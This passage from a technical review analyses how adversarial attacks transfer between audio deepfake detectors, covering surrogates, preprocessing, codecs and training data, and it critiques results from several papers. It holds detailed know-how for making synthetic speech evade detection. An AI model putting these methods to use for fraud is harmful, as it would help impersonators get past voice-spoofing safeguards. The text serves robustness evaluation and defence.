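Transferred attacks were most effective between LCNN and SpecRNet, raising the average EER to between 9 and 13 times its clean value. RawNet3 was a poor surrogate for both and a fairly resistant target.

Attacks also transferred better from LCNN to SpecRNet than from SpecRNet to LCNN. The cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so the difference is probably partly due to the target model. Consistent with this, SpecRNet was more vulnerable than LCNN to white-box attacks.

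The attack that did best with full access did not always transfer best. At the lowest strength, PGD raised LCNN's EER to 0.9501 in the white-box test, and FGSM raised it to 0.8126. When the attacks were transferred from SpecRNet to LCNN, FGSM did better, with an EER of 0.2500 compared with 0.1625 for PGD. PGD recomputes the surrogate's gradient at every step, so it may follow features of the surrogate that the target lacks. FGSM also had a small advantage because its perturbations at each strength could be about a quarter larger than PGD's in $L_2$ norm. From LCNN to SpecRNet, PGD transferred better at every strength.

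### Perturbations that barely cross the boundary

FAB was the most effective white-box attack on RawNet3, raising its EER to as much as 0.8549. But with RawNet3 as the surrogate, FAB left LCNN's EER at 0.0228 at all three strengths, practically the same as without an attack, and SpecRNet's EER was 0.0249, slightly below its clean value.

The first-order condition suggests a reason. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the surrogate's margin. The shortest step that brings it to zero has length $\hat f(x)/\|\hat g\|_2$, and the same step lowers the target's margin by

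$$\hat f(x)\cdot\frac{\|g\|_2}{\|\hat g\|_2}\cdot\cos\theta .$$

If the two detectors have equal margins and equally large gradients, the shortest step that reaches the surrogate's threshold also reaches the target's only when the cosine is 1. In the earlier example, if the surrogate has the same margin and gradient norm as the target, that step has length 0.2. At a cosine of 0.4, it lowers the target's margin by 0.8, but the attacker needs to lower it by 2. Using the whole budget of 0.5 in the same direction reaches the target's threshold. Demontis and colleagues therefore recommend using the full budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

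Research on speaker recognition, the task of identifying who is speaking, gives this some support. In *DAoB*, a 2023 workshop paper, Zhang, Deng and colleagues presented an attack that starts its search at the edge of the permitted range and averages gradients over noisy copies of the recording. They held out each of six systems in turn as the target. Their attack succeeded 89% of the time on average, compared with 70% for PGD, and its perturbations were more than twice as long as PGD's. FGSM's perturbations were longer still but succeeded only 19% of the time, so length helps only in a direction that affects the target's output.

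However, the minimal size of FAB perturbations can't fully explain the result with RawNet3. FAB perturbations computed on LCNN raised SpecRNet's EER to between 0.2129 and 0.3025, and they transferred to RawNet3 better than FGSM or PGD perturbations did. The FAB perturbations also weren't strictly minimal, because Kawa and colleagues chose stronger settings that increased the distortion to roughly the level of the other attacks.

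RawNet3's decision boundary may lie very close to most fakes. Tiny perturbations would then fool RawNet3 but have no effect on LCNN. The published distortion figures can't confirm or rule this out, because they are averaged for each attack setting and not broken down by surrogate.

### Model size as an explanation

Kawa and colleagues concluded that attacks transferred well between LCNN and SpecRNet because the two networks are similar in size, reasoning that networks of different sizes pick up different patterns. SpecRNet has about 278,000 weights and LCNN about 467,000, whereas RawNet3 has 15.5 million. The researchers had first thought the reason was the LFCC front end that LCNN and SpecRNet shared, but they found comparable results when they repeated the attacks with MFCC features.

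The experiment can't separate the effect of network size from that of input type, because RawNet3 is the only large network of the three and the only one that takes raw audio. It also has a different architecture and was trained with a higher learning rate and a different schedule.

The check with MFCC does little to resolve this. MFCC are very similar to LFCC, and if both networks switched to MFCC, they still shared a front end. A better test would compare a small and a large network with the same front end, and then a raw-audio network and an LFCC network of the same size.

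The results of Demontis and colleagues don't support the explanation either. In their evasion experiments, attacks made on simple surrogates transferred better on average whatever the complexity of the target, so similarity to the target did not explain the difference. They measured complexity by the strength of regularisation within one type of model, not by the number of weights.

### The effect of altering real recordings

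Kawa and colleagues altered real recordings as well as fakes, which inflated their transfer results. The amount of inflation depends on how the scores moved. An EER alone does not show this, but a simple model gives a rough estimate.

If the raw scores of real and fake recordings follow two bell curves of equal width, LCNN's clean EER of 0.0227 means that the two averages are four standard deviations apart, with the threshold halfway between them. An attack that moves every fake's score 1.16 standard deviations towards "real" and every real recording's score the same distance towards "fake" raises the EER to 0.20, which is the average reported for attacks on LCNN with SpecRNet as the surrogate. If the attack moves only the fakes' scores by that distance, the EER is 0.08. In this model, altering the real recordings accounts for about two-thirds of the reported rise.

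However, if the operator leaves the threshold where it was, 20% of the fakes pass whether or not anyone alters the real recordings. The EER is lower when only the fakes are altered because it is calculated at a threshold that shifts with the scores. The published figure of 0.2001 therefore doesn't necessarily exaggerate the threat, but it would match the share of fakes that pass only if the attack shifted the scores of real and fake recordings by about the same amount.

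### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can compute one perturbation that fools several surrogates at once. The idea is that the surrogates' gradients share a component with the target's gradient, while the rest of each gradient is specific to one network and partly cancels when the attacker adds the gradients.

Suppose that each of $K$ surrogates has a cosine of $c$ with the target, that their gradients are equally long, and that the peculiar parts are at right angles to one another. The sum of the gradients then has a cosine of

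$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+(1-c^2)/K}}$$

with the target's gradient. If $c$ is 0.30, two surrogates together reach 0.41 and three reach 0.48. In the earlier example, where the attacker needed 0.4, two surrogates would succeed where either one alone would fail. The gain is smaller if the surrogates have the same peculiarities, which is likely when they have similar architectures and training data.

Farooq, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, used a group of surrogates to train a generator, a network that takes in a fake and outputs an altered version. Once trained, the generator needs no separate optimisation for each recording. Four losses guide its training:

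- a perceptual loss, the average difference between the original and altered waveforms
- a forensics loss, which falls as the surrogates classify the altered fakes as real
- a transcription loss, which compares the meaning of automatic transcripts made before and after the alteration
- an adversarial loss from a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell unaltered audio from the generator's output.

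The generator minimises a weighted sum of the four terms, while the surrogates stay fixed. The attack has no hard limit on the size of the perturbation, so its strength cannot be compared directly with that of FGSM or PGD. Farooq and colleagues judged audio quality mainly by two measures borrowed from image processing and reported no listening test.

The paper used surrogates that the networks' developers had already trained on ASVspoof 2019. It tested the attacks on the surrogates themselves (white-box), on smaller and larger versions trained for the purpose (gray-box), and on other networks (black-box). In its headline result, accuracy fell from 98% to 26% in the white-box setting, from 92% to 54% in the gray-box setting, and from 94% to 84% in the black-box setting. Each pair of numbers comes from a single detector on ASVspoof 2019. The table shows those three detectors and the other two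 from the black-box test.

| Detector | Setting | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | WaveFake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Res-TSSDNet | white-box | 98.5% → 26.3% | 95.5% → 0.4% | 97.5% → 0.4% |
| Inc-TSSDNet-S | gray-box | 92.2% → 54.4% | 67.3% → 15.0% | 91.8% → 79.7% |
| MS-ResNet | black-box | 94.7% → 84.5% | 94.8% → 90.5% | 99.1% → 89.2% |
| ResNet | black-box | 99.1% → 85.9% | 98.2% → 62.9% | 99.7% → 63.5% |
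| RawNet2 | black-box | 95.8% → 91.9% | 87.7% → 64.0% | 94.6% → 78.8% |

It is unclear whether the main black-box result, a fall from 94% to 84%, measures transfer to a new network. Farooq and colleagues name the two final surrogates as Res-TSSDNet and MS-ResNet in one passage, and as Res-TSSDNet and Inc-TSSDNet in another. If the first passage is right, the fall was measured on a network used to train the generator.

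The paper also gives the average black-box fall as 6%, but the nine falls in its tables average about 17 percentage points. The RawNet2 results are the safest evidence of transfer because the paper never lists RawNet2 as a surrogate. It lost only 4 points on ASVspoof 2019, where it shares training data with the surrogates, but 16 to 24 points on the other two datasets.

There is little evidence here that the attack transferred because it used several surrogates. Farooq and colleagues compared two surrogates with three but did not test a single surrogate. Adding the third strengthened the attack under two of the four weightings they tested and weakened it slightly under the other two. Zhang and colleagues left one of their seven speaker recognition models out of every group because including it made the attack worse, and they could not explain why. Its gradient may have pointed in a very different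 direction from the others', so that adding it moved the summed gradient away from the target's.

The gray-box results are more useful for assessing the effect of model size because they compare small and large versions of the same design. On ASVspoof 2019, the small versions of Res-TSSDNet and Inc-TSSDNet lost 37 and 38 points of accuracy, while the large versions lost 8 and 9. The target's size therefore seems to matter, but large versions may just be harder to fool from any surrogate, so these results don't confirm that attacks transfer best between networks of similar size.

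### One perturbation for every recording

The June 2026 preprint *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Deepfake Audio Detectors and Vocoder Fingerprint Detectors* compares four attacks, with AASIST as the only surrogate. The attacks are FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, which minimises the size of the perturbation and the classification loss together. Each attack produces a single universal perturbation, which the attacker adds unchanged to every recording. This is harder than computing a new perturbation for each fake, because one perturbation has to suit the gradients of many recordings.

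The researchers fitted the perturbations to speech from HiFi-GAN, a neural vocoder, then applied them to speech from that vocoder and three others. All the speech imitates one female speaker. The table gives averages over the four vocoders for perturbations of the waveform. CQCC are cepstral coefficients with finer frequency resolution at low pitches, and BiLSTM is a recurrent network that processes a sequence in both directions.

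| Attack | AASIST: fakes that pass as real | ResNet with LFCC: wrong vocoder | LCNN with CQCC: wrong vocoder | BiLSTM: wrong vocoder | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 75.3% | 100.0% | 74.8% | 3.3 dB |
| BIM | 100.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 74.5% | 6.6 dB |
| PGD | 34.5% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 35.5% | 33.3 dB |
| Carlini–Wagner | 83.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.4% | 24.3 dB |

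These transfer results don't measure how often fakes pass as real, although they look like the best in audio so far. The three targets identify which vocoder produced a recording, and the preprint counts any wrong answer as a success. A target that attributes HiFi-GAN speech to another vocoder still classifies it as synthetic. Only the AASIST column shows fakes passing as real, and there the attacker has full access to the model.

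The wrong answers may also not result from transfer. FGSM made AASIST, the surrogate, better at detecting fakes. It missed 3% to 7% of them before the attack and none afterwards. There is no obvious reason for a perturbation that fails on its own surrogate to work on other models, yet this one made LCNN fail almost completely and caused frequent errors in the other two targets. Those networks may be sensitive to almost any added noise. The preprint reports no test with random noise of the same loudness, which would have shown whether they are.

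The comparison between attacks is uncertain too. BIM and PGD use the same update rule, budget and number of steps, and differ only in where they start. Yet BIM's noise had more than 20 times the amplitude of PGD's, which is hard to explain if both attacks stayed within the same limit. FGSM and BIM also made the speech harder to transcribe, with word error rates of 17.5% and 12.8%, compared with 4.0% for the unaltered recordings.

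PGD and Carlini–Wagner left the word error rate almost unchanged, so they are more credible as quiet attacks. Among the attacks that perturbed the spectrogram instead of the waveform, only PGD had much effect, mainly on the target with LFCC features.

### How ASVspoof 5 used surrogates

The organisers of the fifth ASVspoof challenge used surrogates to make the test data harder. According to *ASVspoof 5*, the 2024 challenge paper, they started with audiobook recordings from more than 4,000 speakers and split them into three parts with no speakers in common.

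One group of volunteers built text-to-speech systems on the first part. The organisers used the resulting fakes, with real speech from the same part, to train AASIST, RawNet2 and LCNN with LFCC features as surrogate detectors. A second group then built new text-to-speech and voice conversion systems on the second part, submitted cloned voices to the surrogates, and used the scores to tune the systems. Finally, it used the tuned systems to clone speakers from the third part for the development and evaluation sets.

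These volunteers ran query attacks on the surrogates, but their attacks on the entrants' detectors were transfer attacks because they never saw those detectors. They changed how a system generated speech rather than adding a perturbation afterwards. Transfer should have been relatively easy in the part of the challenge that barred outside training data, because entrants there trained on the same sources as the organisers' surrogates, namely real speech from the first part and fakes from the first group of volunteers.

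The two baseline detectors, AASIST and RawNet2, also had the same architectures as two of the surrogates. Their EERs were 29.12% and 36.04%. The organisers attribute these results to recordings made outside a studio and to more advanced fakes. They don't compare tuned and untuned versions of the same system, so the contribution of the surrogates is unknown.

Some of the fakes also carry adversarial filters. Seven of the sixteen attacks in the evaluation set have one, but only four of those use Malafide, the filter designed to fool deepfake detectors. Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, describe it as a linear filter that stays the same over time. With coefficients $h_k$, it replaces each audio sample by a weighted sum of nearby ones:

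$$x_{\text{adv}}[n]=\sum_k h_k\,x[n-k].$$

The attacker fits these few coefficients once for each speech generator and can then apply the filter to a recording of any length. The challenge paper does not name the surrogate used for this step, so it is unclear how much the surrogate differed from the entrants' systems.

The other filter, Malacopula, targets speaker verification systems, which check a speaker's identity. *Malacopula* (2024) also uses surrogates, fitting the filter to two speaker verification models and testing it on a third. Three of the seven filtered attacks in ASVspoof 5 use only this filter, so they are transfer attacks on speaker verification, and any effect on a deepfake detector is incidental.

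Panariello and colleagues found that Malafide raised detectors' error rates about tenfold, even when the attacker had no access to the target. Systems that combined speaker verification with a detector built on a pretrained speech encoder were more robust, whether or not the attacker had access. Most of the best entries in the part of ASVspoof 5 that allowed outside data used this kind of encoder.

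## How much knowledge of the preprocessing helps

A transferred perturbation must still push the target's score in the right direction after the target preprocesses the audio, although the attacker may not know the exact preprocessing settings.

### The chain rule through preprocessing

Write the target as $D(x)=f(t(x))$, where $t$ is the preprocessing and $f$ is the model that receives its output. Let $T$ be the matrix of derivatives of $t$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which the $i$-th number reaching the model changes with the $j$-th audio sample. If $u$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to its own input, the chain rule gives

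$$\nabla_x D = T^{\top}u .$$

A small perturbation $\delta$ therefore changes the score by about $u\cdot(T\delta)$. Only $T\delta$, the perturbation as preprocessing leaves it, affects the model.

The transfer attacker has a surrogate with its own preprocessing matrix $\hat T$ and gradient $\hat u$, and steps along $-\hat T^{\top}\hat u$. The target's score then falls in proportion to

$$u\cdot\big(T\hat T^{\top}\hat u\big).$$

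If both detectors trim a recording to the same window, $T\hat T^{\top}$ is the identity matrix and the trimming does not weaken the attack. If the windows differ, the matrix deletes some entries of $\hat u$ and moves others.

Suppose the surrogate keeps the first four seconds of a nine-second fake and the target keeps seconds two to six. The target discards half of the perturbation, and the other half appears two seconds earlier in the target's input than in the surrogate's. That half still overlaps the same speech, so a network that responded identically to a sound wherever it occurred would still react to the perturbation. Convolutional networks have this property only approximately. If the target keeps the last four seconds instead, it receives none of the perturbation.

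Removing silences shifts later speech in the same way. By contrast, when a detector repeats a 40,000-sample clip to fill a 64,600-sample input, the first 24,600 samples appear twice, and the gradient for each is the sum of the gradients at its two positions.

When the target detector resamples a 48 kHz recording to 16 kHz, it removes everything above 8 kHz, so a perturbation with its energy spread evenly up to 24 kHz loses two-thirds of that energy. An attacker can avoid this loss by creating the perturbation at 16 kHz, which is the usual rate and easy to guess.

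Feature extraction is also part of $t$, and here the matrix depends on the recording. LFCC, MFCC and log-spectrograms take the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. A logarithm is steepest near zero, so faint added sound changes these features most where the recording is quiet. A raw-waveform model has no built-in logarithm step.

### Transfer between feature types

In *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection* (2022), Deng, Chen and colleagues varied the features, their settings and the input length. They trained ResNet on LFCC, MFCC and log-spectrograms, and RawNet on raw waveforms. The models took inputs of 40,000, 48,000 or 64,600 samples, which is 2.5, 3 or about 4 seconds at 16 kHz. The researchers altered only fake audio, using an iterative form of FGSM equivalent to BIM.

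The table gives the share of altered fakes that each target accepted as real, excluding fakes that the target already missed before alteration. All models here take inputs of 64,600 samples.

| Surrogate | Target: LFCC | Target: MFCC | Target: spectrogram | Target: raw waveform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFCC | 1.00 (white-box) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| MFCC | 1.00 | 1.00 (white-box) | 0.99 | 0.00 |
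| Spectrogram | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 (white-box) | 0.00 |
| Raw waveform | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 1.00 (white-box) |
| Ensemble | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Perturbations computed on any one of the three spectral features nearly always fooled the models using the other two, but none fooled RawNet. Perturbations computed on RawNet fooled the spectral models between 39% and 99% of the time.

The angle between two gradients is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry, but the logarithm might. Almost any faint noise, including noise computed for RawNet, would shift the log-energies in quiet parts of the recording, whereas RawNet may respond only to changes of a particular shape. If so, the spectral models are sensitive to noise in general, and this accounts for part of the apparent transfer. Comparing the attacks with random noise of the same loudness would test this, but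 Deng and colleagues don't report doing so.

The ensemble row provides little evidence about transfer. The attacked RawNet belongs to the ensemble, so 0.61 is a white-box result, and the ensemble apparently includes spectral models from the table too. The ensemble attack also had a perturbation budget a quarter larger than the single-surrogate attacks had. Its perturbations never succeeded against RawNets with other input lengths, which were outside the ensemble.

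Other details of the paper call for caution:

- The paper attributes its data to ASVspoof 2021, but the training set has the same 2,580 real and 22,800 fake clips as ASVspoof 2019. The 24,844 test clips probably come from the 2019 data too, perhaps from its development set. That would help explain test accuracies of 99% and above.
- Every white-box entry in the table is 1.00, yet the paper gives an average success rate of 92.5% on the attacked models. The transfer rates may therefore count only fakes that had already fooled the surrogate.
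- The reported signal-to-noise ratios are between 34 and 40 dB. The printed formula takes ten times the logarithm of a ratio of amplitudes, but the usual definition uses a ratio of powers and gives twice the value. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the usual figures would be 69 to 79 dB and the perturbations would be much fainter than they appear.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Deepfake Audio Detectors and Vocoder Fingerprint Detectors* tested PGD attacks that perturbed the spectrogram. Under these attacks, the ResNet with LFCC features named the wrong vocoder almost 100% of the time, while the LCNN with CQCC features did so only 3.75% of the time. The two models differ in architecture as well as in spectral feature, so this is weak evidence that one spectral feature protects against attacks on another.

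### Changed feature settings

Deng and colleagues then kept the surrogates and changed the targets' feature settings. They kept 60 or 80 LFCC coefficients instead of 70 and 30 or 80 MFCC coefficients instead of 40, and computed the spectrogram with a Fourier transform of 1,024 or 3,072 points instead of 2,048. The transfer rate stayed between 0.94 and 1.00 when surrogate and target used the same type of feature, and ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 when they used different spectral features.

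However, these changes were mild. If the filters stayed the same, the 60 LFCC coefficients are the first 60 of the 70. The three spectrograms use the same window length and the same step between windows, so a longer transform only samples the same spectrum on a finer grid. A detector with much longer windows would be a harder test, because longer windows blur together changes over time that short windows keep separate.

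Preprocessing settings mattered more when the surrogate was RawNet. Its perturbations fooled the model with 40 MFCC coefficients 39% of the time and the one with 30 coefficients 22% of the time. They fooled the model with the shortest spectrogram transform 76% of the time, compared with 99% for the other two spectrogram models.

### Input length and the raw-waveform result

Deng and colleagues varied the input length by cutting each attacked fake to its first 48,000 or 40,000 samples, or by extending a shorter one with a repeat of its beginning. "Spectral" in the table covers LFCC, MFCC and spectrograms.

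| Surrogate length → target length | Spectral to spectral | Raw to spectral | Spectral to raw | Raw to raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,600 → 64,600 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.39–0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 (same model) |
| 64,600 → 48,000 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.23–0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 64,600 → 40,000 | 0.73–1.00 | 0.02–0.82 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 40,000 → 48,000 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.61–0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 40,000 → 64,600 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.45–0.99 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.01 |

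The 1.00 in the last column comes from attacking a model and testing on that same model, while every other entry in the column comes from a RawNet with different weights. Both the input length and the training run changed, so the column does not establish that an attacker who gets the length wrong has almost no chance against a raw-waveform detector.

The training run is the more likely cause. Cutting a clip from 64,600 to 48,000 samples removes only the last quarter of the perturbation and leaves the rest in place, which should reduce its effect by roughly a quarter if the perturbation is evenly spread. When the target extends a clip from 40,000 to 48,000 samples, it keeps the entire perturbation and repeats part of it, yet the success rate was still zero.

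A second RawNet with the same input length and a different random starting point would have separated the effect of input length from the effect of separate training. Without it, the experiment can't show that hiding the input length protects a detector, or that attacks never transfer between separately trained raw-waveform models. Tests by Liu and colleagues on four such detectors suggest that attacks can transfer between them.

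With the spectral models, the attacks transferred even though the weights also differed at each length. Trimming had a visible effect only at the shortest length, where the lowest rate fell to 0.73. All the cuts started at the beginning of the clip, so they tested the loss of part of a perturbation but not a shift in its position.

Deng, Dong and colleagues took up this problem in a second paper, *SA* (2022). They assume that the target cuts long recordings at a random point, and they report that standard attacks become much weaker after cutting or repetition. Their "sliding attack" takes segments of different lengths from different places in the fake, passes them to surrogates with matching input lengths, and adds up the gradients. On unseen RawNets, they report a success rate 192% higher than the best earlier attack's, or nearly three times as high. The new rate could still be low if the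 earlier one was near zero.

The paper justifies adding the gradients by arguing that they are similar across models. For a stretch of audio shared by several inputs, each gradient agreed in sign with the sum of all four at more than 60% of the samples, which the researchers compare with 50% for unrelated gradients. But that baseline is too low, because each gradient is part of the sum. Four unrelated gradients of equal size, with normally distributed values, would each agree with their sum at about 67% of samples, so the measurement is consistent with no similarity.

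### Averaging over unknown preprocessing

The sliding attack is a special case of a more general method. An attacker who doesn't know $t$ can draw many plausible versions of it at random and look for a perturbation that works on average:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J\big(\hat f(t_i(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $\hat f$ is the surrogate's model and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the random draws. The gradient of this sum is the average of the gradients through each version of the preprocessing. As when an attacker combines several surrogates, parts of the gradient that help for only one trimming point or resizing factor tend to cancel.

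Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, tried this on four video detectors from the top three entries in the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public competition. Each detector finds the face in a frame, crops and resizes it, and passes it to an image classifier. The detectors find and crop faces differently, which the researchers identify as an obstacle to transfer. They therefore averaged over random shifts, changes of resolution and added noise, and tested the attack on 100 fake and 100 real videos.

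A plain iterative attack always fooled its own surrogate and fooled the other detectors 38% of the time on average. Averaging over transformations raised the 38% to 61%, but it also increased the largest change to any pixel from 0.0077 to 0.0135 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be because both attacks stop once they succeed, and succeeding under several transformations takes a larger perturbation. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with perturbations of equal size.

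The same results offer a rough check on shared preprocessing, and they suggest that a common face finder gave the attacker little or no advantage. Two of the detectors came from the same team and used the same face finder but different classifiers. Plain attacks built on one of them fooled the other 12.0% of the time and the two outside detectors 13.0% and 12.5% of the time. In the reverse direction, the rates were 22.0% for the same-team detector and 21.0% and 15.5% for the outside two. Sharing a classifier architecture seemed to matter more. Attacks built on the best surrogate fooled the detector with the same architecture 94.0% of the time, despite its different face finder, and the other two detectors 66.5% and 49.5% of the time.

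Later work outside audio supports averaging. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on a file-type classifier. Hiding the preprocessing settings made attacks built on a single surrogate much less likely to transfer, but using many surrogates with varied settings brought the success rate back above 90%.

### Why unknown preprocessing also slows query attacks

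A query attacker can do without knowledge of the preprocessing, but ignoring it can make the perturbation much larger. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, ran label-only attacks on an image classifier with and without preprocessing. In their main example, the average perturbation grew from 3.7 to 28.5 in $L_2$ norm when the system resized or compressed the image first.

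An attack that ignores the preprocessing also changes values that the target discards. If the attacker submits $N$ numbers and the target uses only $n$ of them, a perturbation spread evenly over all $N$ is longer than necessary by a factor of $\sqrt{N/n}$. This factor is 1.14 for an image cropped from 256 to 224 pixels a side, where the measured excess was 8% to 16%. It is 4.6 for an image reduced from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by keeping single pixels and dropping the rest. In that case, HopSkipJump's average perturbation was 16.5 when it ignored the resizing and 3.7 when it accounted for it.

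Audio detectors discard less of their input than the models in the image experiments. Trimming nine seconds of audio to four gives a factor of 1.5, so a query attacker who ignored the trimming would lose much less.

A query attacker can also identify the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues start with two almost identical images that get different labels, so nearly any further change would flip one of the labels. They then alter both images in a way that a guessed preprocessing step would undo completely. If neither label changes, the guess is probably right. Identifying a typical resizing step took about 50 queries, and an arbitrary one about 630.

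In these experiments, the weakest attack that accounted for the preprocessing did better than every attack that ignored it. This result doesn't apply directly to transfer attackers. Their surrogate already includes some preprocessing, which may be nearly right, but they can't check a guess against the target, so they can only average over the kinds of preprocessing it might use.

### Codecs and telephone lines

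Telephone networks and messaging apps compress speech, so a fake may pass through a codec that neither the attacker nor the operator chose. A codec rounds numbers and drops detail, so it has no usable derivative for the chain rule. Attackers often use the identity matrix as its derivative, as if the codec returned the audio unchanged. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) points out that this shortcut relies on the output being close to the input.

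The shortcut works against only some codecs. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022), it worked for white-box attackers against AAC and MP3 at a variable bit rate but failed against codecs with a constant bit rate, including Opus, Speex and AMR, which are common in calls. A transfer attacker, who also lacks the weights, should find these at least as difficult. Query attacks worked better against constant-rate codecs because they measure the codec's effect instead of assuming it. FAKEBOB, for example, reduced accuracy by 53.3% with constant-rate AAC.

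Older results disagree on how well perturbations survive codecs. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021), which attacked detectors over telephone lines, treats the codec's losses as noise that may neutralise a perturbation, but its researchers expected most of theirs to survive because codecs keep the parts of a signal that people need to hear. Codecs also try to discard inaudible detail, so this reasoning works against an attacker whose perturbation is inaudible. In speech recognition, *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) found that MP3, AAC, Speex and Opus all failed to remove its adversarial noise. A CAPTCHA only has to remain understandable to people, so its noise can be louder than a fraudster's.

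*Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) reports that compression alone significantly impaired detection, even when the audio still sounded good. Neural codecs, which compress speech with a trained network, were especially harmful. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that earlier robustness studies focused on noise, channel effects and conventional codecs, and left out neural codecs.

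A codec can therefore remove a perturbation and still help the fake pass the detector. To separate the two effects, an evaluation has to score the same fakes with and without the perturbation, and each version with and without the codec. It should also not assume that compression removes every attack. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) found that, in attacks on language models that accept audio, perturbations made inside a neural codec's representation survived compression that discarded changes to the waveform.

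### Operations, parameters and feature types

Knowing the type of input the model receives appears to matter most of the three kinds of knowledge. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the attacker gained far more from knowing whether the target used spectral features or raw audio than from knowing which spectral feature it used. Kawa and colleagues likewise found little change when they replaced LFCC with MFCC. However, both papers compare raw-waveform networks with spectral networks of a different architecture, so architecture may explain part of the effect.

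Exact parameters seem to matter much less for spectral detectors, at least for small changes in feature settings and for cuts that start at the beginning of a clip. The question is open for raw-waveform detectors because none of these experiments retrained RawNet without also changing its input length.

There is even less evidence on the preprocessing operations. Kawa and colleagues did not vary them, and Deng and colleagues changed only the length and the features. A direct test would remove operations such as silence removal from the surrogate one at a time and measure how much less often attacks transfer to the target. It would also need several copies of the target with identical preprocessing and different random starting points, because the transfer rate between those copies is the baseline for any effect of preprocessing.

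The choice of surrogate can determine the result of such a test. An evaluator who used only spectral surrogates would have concluded that the 2022 RawNet was immune, although a white-box attack fooled it every time. Evaluators could make the same mistake with today's leading detectors, which feed raw audio to a pretrained speech encoder. Deng and colleagues did not test that kind of front end.

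## How much knowledge of the training data helps

A transfer attacker who reproduces the target's preprocessing still needs data to train the surrogate. The attacker may have the target's exact training files, or know only the names of its datasets or the speech encoder it uses.

### Predictive but fragile cues

The usual explanation of why shared data helps comes from image classification. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that perturbations exploit real regularities in the training data, which models learn because they help predict the label.

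Let a feature $f$ be any number computed from the recording, scaled to average zero over the training data, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a fake and $-1$ for a real recording. The feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,s\,f(x)\,] > 0 .$$

It is robustly useful if it still points the right way after the worst change that the perturbation budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} s\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

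A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is predictive but fragile.

Suppose a vocoder leaves a faint high-frequency residue, and a measure of it averages $+1$ in fakes and $-1$ in real recordings. If a perturbation within the budget can lower this value by 3, a typical fake ends up at $-2$, which counts as evidence that the recording is real. Unnatural rhythm might separate fakes from real speech equally well but shift by only 0.1 under the same budget. Ordinary training includes no attacks, so it rewards using both features equally. Most networks trained on this vocoder's output will therefore learn to use the residue, and a perturbation that reverses it will affect many of them. Training on fakes that lack the residue does not reward a network for using it.

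Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by altering images until a trained network put each one in a wrong class, then relabelling each image with that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a fresh network trained on these images classified unaltered images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained cues that also hold for them. Architectures that learned more from this training set were also easier to fool with perturbations from the original network.

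The experiment does not show how much of the transfer between audio detectors happens because they learned the same cues. Detectors that react to almost any faint noise would also share a weakness, even if they had learned different cues.

### A dataset's name, its files and a shared encoder

An attacker who knows that the developer used WaveFake knows which vocoders produced the fakes and can train on speech from the same ones. That should be enough to reproduce any cue that these vocoders leave in all their output.

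An attacker who has the developer's exact training files also has the chance patterns in that sample, such as a microphone that happens to appear mostly in the real recordings. Knowing only the dataset's name doesn't provide these patterns, since a second random draw from the pool of fakes that Kawa and colleagues used would have shared few files with the first. The attacker may not need the exact files, though, because in the handwritten-digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, attacks transferred between models trained on separate images from the same source.

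A pretrained speech encoder is also shaped by the unlabelled speech it learned from. An attacker who downloads the same encoder gets the effects of that training without knowing anything about the fakes the developer later used. If fine-tuning leaves most of the encoder's sensitivities in place, the attacker's surrogate and the target detector will share them.

A simple model shows how these kinds of knowledge could combine. Suppose each detector's gradient is the sum of three orthogonal parts. One comes from the labelled training data and makes up a share $a$ of the gradient's squared length, another comes from the encoder and makes up a share $b$, and the rest is specific to the training run. The cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is then $a$ if the two detectors share only the data, $b$ if they share only the encoder, and $a+b$ if they share both.

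With $a=0.25$ and $b=0.30$, sharing both gives a cosine of 0.55. The earlier worked example required at least 0.4, so the attack would succeed only if the detectors shared both. Doubling the perturbation budget would lower the requirement to 0.2, and sharing either one would be enough. An experiment can therefore find that shared data makes no difference or that it determines whether the attack succeeds, depending on the attack's strength.

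### Sixty image detectors

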